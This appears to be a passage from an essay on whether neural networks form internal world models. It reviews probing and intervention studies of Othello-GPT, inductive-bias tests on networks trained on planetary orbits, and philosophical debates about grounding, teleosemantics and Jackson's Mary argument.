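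To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still made an illegal prediction only 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on the full range of games. Yetman takes this as evidence against the view that language models are huge look-up tables, which match each input with a stored output. A defender of that view could say that the retrieval is approximate. A translation program that has stored *chaton* for "kitten" might also produce it for "kitty", because the words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such a program represents letter pairs. That is fair, but representing letter pairs, which are features of spelling, does not bring the program closer to representing cats.

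Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The network seemed to hold a board in some complicated form.

The complication came from asking whether each square was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so converting "mine" to "black"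 requires combining the state of the square with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The network can predict legal moves without this conversion, because they depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

### Whether the probe does the work

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, and a program to compute it would be easy to write. A sufficiently powerful probe might therefore extract only the moves from a model's activations and then compute the board on its own. If so, the probe's success would not show that the model represents the board.

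Li and colleagues ran the same nonlinear probes on an untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves by accident, and the error stayed at about 25 per cent. This is some evidence that the probes were not computing the answer on their own, but training might only have made the record of moves easier for them to read. Linear probes reduce this concern further because they can compute very little.

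Intervening on the activations tests this more directly. Li and colleagues took a game in progress and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, such as a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The network then computed its next move as usual. The probe plays no part in choosing moves, so if the board existed only in the probe, there would be no reason to expect the network's predictions to fit the altered board.

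After the edit, the network's predictions fit the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues compared the network's N most probable moves with the legal ones, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board's legal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited network made about one illegal prediction in every 17 positions. Another thousand test boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network can't have memorised what to play on them, and there the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

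Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction from a linear probe to the activations, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the edit. This is better evidence than the original edits, which adjusted the activations step by step and so could have caused more side effects. It also meets the condition about error, because when the researchers made the internal board false, the network made the wrong moves that the false board would predict.

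The result doesn't depend on one particular network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and found that all seven learned similar features of the board.

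### MetaOthello and the scrambled board

Othello-GPT learned one game, whereas a language model must handle text from many sources that follow different and sometimes conflicting rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied this problem on a small scale with a family of games, each defined by its starting board, its rule for which moves are legal and its rule for how a move changes the board. Their networks were the same size as Othello-GPT, with eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer (mechanisms that bring in information from earlier moves) and 512 activations per position. They trained some networks on a single game and others on 40 million sequences drawn equally from two games. All the networks came close to the best possible predictions.

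A linear probe for a fact such as "C3 is mine" amounts to a direction in a space of 512 dimensions. Chawla and colleagues took the networks that had learned two games and compared each fact's direction in ordinary Othello with its direction in the variant. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. They then looked for the rotation that best matched the full set of directions from one game to the set from the other.

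| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost trapped discs change colour | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Discs start spread out, a move need only be next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
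| Iago | Same rules, but the words for the squares are scrambled | 0.03 | 0.98 |

In Iago, the word that stands for C4 in ordinary Othello might stand for H1. The probes for the two boards have a similarity of 0.03 before rotation, as one would expect from unrelated directions, and 0.98 after it. But a rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible that fitting one to randomly shuffled probes already gives a similarity of 0.68. The 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68, which is still a large difference.

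Similar directions might still do different work in the network, so Chawla and colleagues also intervened. At every layer they replaced the activations h as follows:

h → h + γw

Here w is the probe's direction for the state they wanted a square to have, and γ is the strength of the push, which they set to 5. When they edited a board in one game with directions from the other game's probe, the predicted moves changed almost as reliably as with the game's own directions, even for DelFlank, whose rules are very different.

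For Iago they used a more demanding test. They estimated a single rotation from the activations for pairs of matching games, then gave the network new sequences in the ordinary vocabulary. Applying the rotation at any one of the first seven layers made the network's predictions nearly perfect for the scrambled vocabulary. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is guessing, the score without the rotation was −2.9, meaning the network was confidently wrong. The rotation worked on games that weren't used to estimate it, so the flexibility behind the chance level of 0.68 can't explain this result.

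The pattern of relations among squares that the network learned therefore doesn't depend on the particular symbols, much as a street plan is the same with street names in French or Japanese. The two games' directions for the same square are almost at right angles, however, so the network may hold two boards of the same shape rather than a single board that serves both games. The shared pattern also doesn't show what the board is about, because any game with the same structure would fit the network's activations equally well, whether people played it with discs, with coloured stones or only on paper.

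The networks also had to identify which rules applied. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a short pathway through the fourth and fifth layers. After openings that fitted both games, some moves were legal in only one of them. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, 48 per cent normally went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the pathway one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and steering it the other way cut it to 1 per cent. With the pathway disabled, the network still gave 96 per cent of its probability to legal moves, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold. A test of overall accuracy would have missed nearly all of these effects.

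### Breaking the rules

A network could track the board without representing that a move breaks the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examined this in Othello-GPT by inserting three kinds of illegal move into games: playing on an occupied square, playing where no discs would be trapped, and playing out of turn. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and the three kinds of illegal move from one another, although the network had trained only on legal games.

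Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how much the activations change from one move to the next, compares this with the usual change at that stage of a legal game, and gives a move a high score if the changes after it are smaller than those before it. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure rose to about 75 per cent when they first used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into simpler components.

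That is modest, and the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap considerably. More importantly, Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. They have shown that the activations carry information about legality, but not that the network uses it to choose a move.

### Evidence from larger models

General-purpose language models are harder to study because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind ordinary text. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, avoided this by using planning problems, where every state is known. In one, a robot arm has to stack blocks in a given order. It can pick up a block only if it is holding nothing and the block has nothing on top. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on written plans. They had each version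 generate a plan, stopped at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. They then ran probes on the model's activations for each action.

The probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions and recover some facts about the state of the blocks but not others. The training plans had contained only valid actions and usually didn't spell out the intermediate states, so the models had learned to track at least part of the blocks' state without explicit instruction. Models trained on plans that wandered through many states generally tracked the blocks better internally than models trained on efficient plans. Similarly, Othello-GPT networks trained on random games had a more accurate internal board than those trained on championship games.

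This is good evidence that a real language model can acquire such information, but it comes only from probes, on a model trained specially for the task. The evidence that larger models use such information comes from interventions on single facts. When researchers suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state for preeclampsia, its next question was about a symptom of a different disease. Nobody has yet edited a large language model's entire representation of a complex situation and shown that its answers change to match, as Li and colleagues did with a board.

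### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Even if a probe can read a fact from a model, the model may not act on it. Emami and colleagues found that some models' activations clearly separated valid from invalid actions, but the probabilities the models gave to those actions didn't separate them well. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which networks that kept the features of their input separate still failed on new combinations of those features. A hospital's model could likewise have an internal state that distinguishes safe from unsafe doses and still recommend an unsafe one.

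The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed intervention that the network doesn't use the information. In one game, Li and colleagues changed a disc's represented colour at one layer, but the next layer used information from earlier moves to change it back. They had to repeat the edit through several layers before it lasted, so testing only a single layer would have given the wrong answer.

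A network can also have more than one way of doing a task, so evidence that it uses a representation does not show that it always relies on it. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its internal board becomes correct, so it probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the internal board in such positions, the predictions still changed to match, so the network uses the board as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. Typically, a neuron becomes active when a certain diagonal makes a certain move legal. The researchers silenced the neurons for one such pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, this almost eliminated the move from the network's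 predictions in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore matter, but the network still predicted the move in most positions, which suggests that other mechanisms also support it.

Finally, the Othello-GPT result depends on the training data even within Othello, so it does not prove that large language models have an internal model of the world, though people often treat it as proof. Cao and colleagues recount a study by Vafa and others of the version trained on championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board, and it mostly produced invalid games once researchers had replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Chawla and colleagues note that they tested only one size of network, with two games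 at a time in equal proportions, and trained each network only once. Othello has just 64 squares with three possible states each, yet researchers spent months testing for those states in the wrong terms. Claims that a model represents a contract or a patient are harder to test because there is no agreed list of parts and states to look for.

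## Testing whether representations answer to reality

A network's internal model can give good predictions and still differ from the process that produces the data. Astronomers had a model like this for most of the seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler announced in 1609 that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who fits the right ellipse to a planet's past positions can say very accurately where it will be next year. But the ellipse gives no reason for the motion, and it is no help with a falling apple or the tides. Isaac Newton's law of 1687 covers all of these. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

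F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law together with Newton's laws of motion, and so do the small departures from an ellipse that occur when one planet pulls on another.

A network that had learned only that planets move in ellipses would still represent something real, because Kepler was right about the shape of orbits. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned gravity. Probes and interventions can fail to reveal this mistake, because they test whether a network contains and uses a particular fact, and a network that fits ellipses contains many facts about planets. Another approach is to give the network a new task and see what learning transfers.

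### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this type that doesn't look inside the network. A few examples never determine the right answer for new cases, so every learner has to favour some ways of extending the examples over others. These tendencies are called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements of the force on a planet will look for a rule that involves mass and distance. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics from training on orbits, a little further training on forces should lead it to the same kind of rule.

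The researchers first have to specify the world model they are testing for, as a function φ that assigns each input *x* a state φ(*x*). In Othello, *x* is a list of moves and φ(*x*) is the resulting board. They then make up many small data sets in which the label depends only on the state, train a fresh copy of the network on each one, and compare the copies' predictions. Let *m*_D be the network after training on data set D, and let 1(*a*, *b*) equal 1 if *a* and *b* are the same and 0 otherwise. The two measures are:

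R-IB = E[ 1(*m*_D(*x*), *m*_D(*x*′)) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(*m*_D(*x*), *m*_D(*x*′)) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) ]

E stands for the average over data sets and pairs of inputs. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is how often the network gives the same answer for two inputs in the same state. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is how often it gives different answers for two inputs in different states.

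One of the test problems, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, makes a good small example. A walker starts at position 1 on a short line and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. Consider four walks:

| Walk | Steps | Final position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | right, stay, stay | 2 |
| b | stay, stay, right | 2 |
| c | right, right, stay | 3 |
| d | right, stay, right | 3 |

Suppose each data set labels only walks a and d, each with a 0 or a 1. One learner labels walks by their final position, so it gives b the same label as a, and c the same label as d. Another uses the last step, so it gives c the same label as a (both end in "stay") and b the same label as d. The table lists their predictions for a, b, c and d, in that order.

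| Labels of a and d | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

Both learners fit the training labels perfectly. Two pairs of walks end at the same position (a with b, and c with d), which gives eight comparisons over the four data sets. The position learner's answers match in all eight, for an R-IB of 1, and the last-step learner's match in four, for an R-IB of 0.5. The other four pairs end at different positions, which gives sixteen comparisons. The position learner's answers differ in eight of them, for a D-IB of 0.5, and the last-step learner's differ in four, for a D-IB of 0.25.

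Even the position learner can't get a D-IB of 1, because random labels give two positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a learner that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

### Orbits without gravity

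Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions either weekly or every six months. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers, similar in size to a small GPT-2, to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

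The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously, so it makes little sense to ask whether two states are exactly the same. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a more general version of the probe, which measures how close the network's answers are for each pair of inputs. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

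They also tested for the force directly. After further training on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the network predicted the remaining forces badly. For a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the strengths of force that the network predicted. Five samples of predictions led to five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them was

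F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which makes the force independent of distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same software recovered Newton's law all five times.

One possible objection is that the network lacked the information it needed to predict the force. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the positions alone don't reveal that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. Their training data for the larger test included two true forces from each test system, which in principle was enough to fix the effect of the masses and leave only the effect of distance to predict. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and recovered the formula F ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*. In this formula the force does weaken with distance, but at the wrong rate, and the second mass is missing.

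In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions in five solar systems, with ten force values for each. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. The result is a warning that a system may be able to state a law without applying it, but it doesn't measure current models, because much stronger ones have since replaced all three.

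### Legal moves without the board

Vafa and colleagues compared five network designs on the lattice and on Othello. All five learned to continue the sequences almost perfectly, and more than 99 per cent of their top predictions in Othello were legal. They scored much lower on the probe. On a lattice of five positions, the transformer (the design behind GPT-2 and most language models) had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an older design called an LSTM had 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer had 0.70 and 0.62 in Othello.

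Different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network trained only to predict legal moves gains little from telling such boards apart. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for these pairs. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and the other designs showed the same gap. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to the part of training that strengthens features that help predict the immediate next move.

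This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT uses an accurate internal board, because that evidence concerned the task it trained on. The inductive bias probe tests what a network relies on when it learns a different task from a hundred examples. Similarly, a taxi driver may know every street in a city but, given a few house prices, still guess the others from district names.

The probe's scores also need careful interpretation. A transformer not trained on Othello had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84, so by these measures it did better than the trained one. But the trained network did much better on new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it identified which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. Training on moves had evidently given it something reusable that the two scores did not capture. Vafa and colleagues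 did find that higher scores generally went with better performance on such tasks, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

### Training that favours the true law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its internal vector had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions for the planets, the network can't work out the distance between them, let alone 1/*r*².

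They trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added random noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than the ones trained on bins. What they represented depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

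A little mechanics explains why two positions lead to forces. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's position *r* follows

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and *a*(*t*) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only *r*(*t*) and *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) has too little data to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute something equivalent to *a*(*t*). The researchers' choice of two positions therefore largely determined that the network would use Newton's description. The problem was also easier than the original one, because every sun had the same mass and stayed in the same place. Since Liu and colleagues used linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, their results don't show that the network would apply Newton's mechanics to a new task. The networks given more past positions made more accurate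 forecasts, so training for accuracy alone may well favour the ellipse.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the prediction of the next position but gave the network extra goals during training. One was to estimate the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, adding this goal reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun). Some of the gain may have come from the information about speed and mass that this goal provided. When both networks received speeds and masses directly, the one with the extra goal did better in only three of five runs.

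Another version used positions relative to the star and had to predict how its own internal state for a planet would change from one step to the next. After further training on 25 force values per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. A cosine of 1 means a perfect match in direction, and a constant error of 57 degrees would give 0.54. This is a real improvement, although it comes from a single run of the original training. The result is still poor, given that the true force always points towards the star.

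The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. They cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers built his laws of motion into it. But neither follow-up produced a general-purpose network that passes the inductive bias probe for Newton's mechanics, and both made progress by using what physicists already know.

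### What makes a vector about anything

If a network did pass, its internal states would match the structure of planetary motion, but they would match other things too. A charged particle moving around a fixed opposite charge also obeys an inverse-square law and, in classical physics, follows an ellipse. So we can still ask what makes the network's vectors, its lists of internal numbers, about planets rather than charges.

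*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) takes up this question for language models. It adapts the question from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they stand for. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of words.

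People who say a model needs "grounding" can mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings, and the table illustrates each with a representation of soup.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | soup itself |
| Sensorimotor | stored tastes, sights and movements, such as lifting a spoon |
| Relational | other words, such as "broth" and "bowl" |
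| Communicative | another speaker's use of "soup", so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | an entry about soup in a store of facts |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A stored taste of soup, for example, is itself an internal state, and something still has to make it about soup.

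Adding senses to a model is therefore less decisive than it seems. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns from millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its word for soup would have rich connections to tastes and movements, but the network would still have learned from recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model learns from their writing. They conclude that neither senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They accept that the recordings would contain far more detail about soup than any text does, but regard that as a difference of degree.

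### Causes plus a history of selection

Their own answer comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a state depends on the function it has acquired. The first of their two conditions is that the state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes. This can't be enough, since tree rings meet the condition too. Another difficulty is that if a state meant whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a blow to the head, which might cause a thought that normally means "dog". We don't want to say that the thought is about blows to the head.

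The second condition, which deals with error, is that the state must have a history of selection, meaning that evolution, learning or training preserved it because it carried that information. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because detecting edges was useful. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, and that failure makes the firing a misrepresentation.

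A model trained on text might meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text, most of whom have encountered soup. People often rely on similarly long chains. Few people who talk about enriched uranium have ever been near any, but their words are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on further training with human ratings. Raters reward truthful answers, so this training tends to preserve internal states that help the model give true answers. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), retains both conditions. In a summary written after its publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that predicting the next item may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where predictions succeed because the model tracks the board.

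The raters who score a model's answers during training are the weak point, because they can only reward what seems true to them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a model's history of selection depends on these people for its connection to the world. Teleosemantics, which explains what a representation means by what it was selected to do, gained its credibility from animals that had to find food and escape predators, while training selects language models for adequate language. Training rewards a model for repeating its raters' mistakes, whereas a frog that snaps at pebbles goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes.

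Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a borrowed connection is still a connection, as it is with uranium. That seems right where raters can check the facts, for example on the capital of France. It is less convincing where they judge by plausibility, since training could then have preserved a state because it made answers sound true. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related question of whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On the teleosemantic account, settling these questions requires finding out what each state contributed during training.

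The theory's standard for representation is also easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, noted that engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour too. A teleosemanticist can probably accept that an oven's controller represents temperature in a minimal way. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and explicitly not that the model understands anything or has a mind.

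### The argument that models only borrow

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. They use category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to propositions about the world. In the first, the person consults and interprets texts. In the second, the person prompts a trained model and interprets its output. The human route also includes an arrow for experience that goes directly to the world, which the model's route lacks.

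Let *h* be the person's situation, including the question and what the person already knows. P_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content in that situation, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a person would read off the model's answer. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

and any proposition outside the human set is a hallucination. Suppose that the only reliable source on a restaurant's soup is a menu that lists lentils and cumin. An answer that mentions only lentils is sound. An answer that adds celery is a hallucination, even if the cook happened to put celery in this morning. And if the menu is wrong about the cumin, a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating. Floridi and colleagues accept that a hallucination can be true and a sound answer false. Their standard for the model is what people could responsibly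 say about the soup, and the soup itself comes in only through them.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that a text-trained model is connected to the world through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as an indirect connection, while Floridi and colleagues count it as dependence on other people's connections. The diagram can't settle which description is better, because it assumes that the arrow is missing. But the missing arrow does make an important practical difference. If the menu and a customer's review contradict each other about the celery, a person can taste the soup, while a model limited to text can only look for more text.

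### What can correct a model

Training on text penalizes a model according to how well it predicts what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. Many cookbooks have claimed that searing meat seals in the juices, and training on them makes a model assign this false claim a higher probability. Other text can correct such errors to some extent, because writers disagree, report measurements and expose one another's mistakes.

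Sensors provide a more independent check, since a camera's image of the soup doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Training a network to predict the next image penalizes its mistakes about how steam rises. But captions on training images can be as mistaken as any other text, and the network may learn only patterns of pixels.

A system that acts also faces the consequences of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary discusses models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements together. They argue that at least some internal states in these systems persist because they help to choose actions that succeed. A robot that misjudges the weight of a pan spills the soup, regardless of what the recipe said. But the spill only counts as correction if it changes something in the robot. A robot that only imitates recorded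 movements is learning from a record, much like the network with the implants.

Formal proof checkers involve no senses. A checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, the checker accepts the step to "12 is even". It rejects the step to "every even number is a multiple of 4", no matter how many people have written it. Developers can use a checker to discard a model's failed attempts, in which case the model and checker together get the proof right. They can also use the checker's results as rewards in training. Training then preserves internal states because they lead to valid proofs, which gives the model a history of selection that doesn't depend on what raters find plausible.

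In 2026, AI solved problems that mathematicians had left open, so it had no existing proofs to copy. Its proofs are correct because their conclusions follow from the axioms, not because they agree with what people had written.

Results like these pose a problem for the standard Floridi and colleagues propose. If P_human(*h*) contains only what people have worked out so far, a new proof counts as a hallucination. If it contains everything an ideal reasoner could derive from reliable content, the proof is sound, but the standard now includes truths nobody had known. The second reading fits their definition better. On that reading, a model that learned from human descriptions can find truths those descriptions don't contain, at least in mathematics.

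A proof checker can verify only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into the formal language, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. It also can't test whether a system of geometry fits physical space or whether the soup is hot. Although people choose the axioms and write the checker, they don't decide what follows from the axioms. In that respect, mathematics fits the ordinary definition of reality as what is so whatever anyone thinks.

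The PRMO claim that language models have no contact with the world except through human writing is therefore too broad. It fairly describes a text-only model's relation to the physical world. But it doesn't hold for a robot whose failures change its training, or for mathematics, where a system without senses can be wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. A defender of the framework could answer that a formal proof consists entirely of symbols, while the Real is what symbols can't capture, but by that standard human mathematicians have no access to the Real either.

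Most practical claims have no proof checker. If a hospital wants to know whether a model's representation of preeclampsia answers to the disease, it should find out whether training ever penalised the model for being wrong about what happened to patients, or only for departing from textbooks and doctors' ratings.

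## Separating what needs perception from what needs experience

A robot with a thermometer in the soup can discover that a recipe was wrong about the temperature. Claiming that the robot also feels the soup's heat would require separate evidence.

The PRMO framework puts perception and experience under one heading, Perception. *The Post-Turing Condition* (Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues, 2026) defines human Perception as situated access to oneself and to the world "as disclosed through individual experience". For machines, it defines perception as a learned capacity that joins a trained model to sensors, so that the machine can distinguish states of the world and respond to them from where it is. Only the first definition includes experience, so a robot could satisfy the second without anyone knowing whether it satisfied the first. It is clearer to keep "perception" for the sensing and ask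 about experience separately.

Engineers can test for perception. They can heat the soup, swap the bowl, cover the camera or move the robot to the other side of the table, and check whether the robot's internal states and actions change to match. Nobody has a comparable test for experience, and asking the system doesn't help. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how strongly it experienced various things through the senses. It kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked how strongly people experience them instead. But in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4, which they describe as text-only, to explain its guess about the colours of an instruction manual, and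 its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". Both answers reflect what the models had learned to write, so neither is evidence about whether they feel anything.

### Fred and Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) invented two characters who make the difference clearer. One of them, Fred, sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles that look the same colour to everyone else. If experimenters blindfold him, shuffle the tomatoes and then remove the blindfold, he makes the same two piles again, so they can be sure he sees a difference others miss. They may even find the part of his visual system responsible, but they still don't know what the extra colour looks like to him.

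Mary, the better known of the two, is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw colours for the first time. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, and that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false.

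The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes several ways to resist this conclusion. According to the ability hypothesis, Mary gains no new information, only the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. One objection is that she can also use what she has learned in reasoning, such as "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that", which suggests that she has learned a fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that Mary has to know what red looks like before she can acquire these abilities, so that knowledge can't consist in having them.

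Other physicalists say that Mary becomes acquainted with red without learning any new fact about it, like someone who has read all about a city and finally visits it. But it is hard to say what this acquaintance is. If it is only the experience itself, they are just saying that Mary has a new experience, which nobody denies. A third group holds that she uses a new concept to think about a fact she already knew, as someone who knows a lot about water might later learn to think of it as H₂O. They then have to explain the new concept without appealing to anything non-physical.

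Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana when she came out, she could scan her own brain, recognise the activity that goes with seeing blue and spot the trick. Dennett thought we find this hard to believe because we underestimate how much she would know. Jackson abandoned his argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist, though others still defend it.

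For judging machines, the dispute over physicalism matters less than what each reply implies about a system that has only read about red. If Mary gains an ability to recognise red things, engineers can give a machine at least part of that ability with a camera and test whether they succeeded. If she instead becomes acquainted with how red looks, a camera may not be enough. In 1982 Jackson defended the possibility that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world, in which case no behaviour could reveal whether a machine had experiences.

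Mary is also a poor analogy for a language model. She sees shades of grey and knows the complete science of colour, while a text-only model cannot see at all and has only what people happened to write. Researchers can measure how much of the sensory world people have put into words.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. He thought that someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

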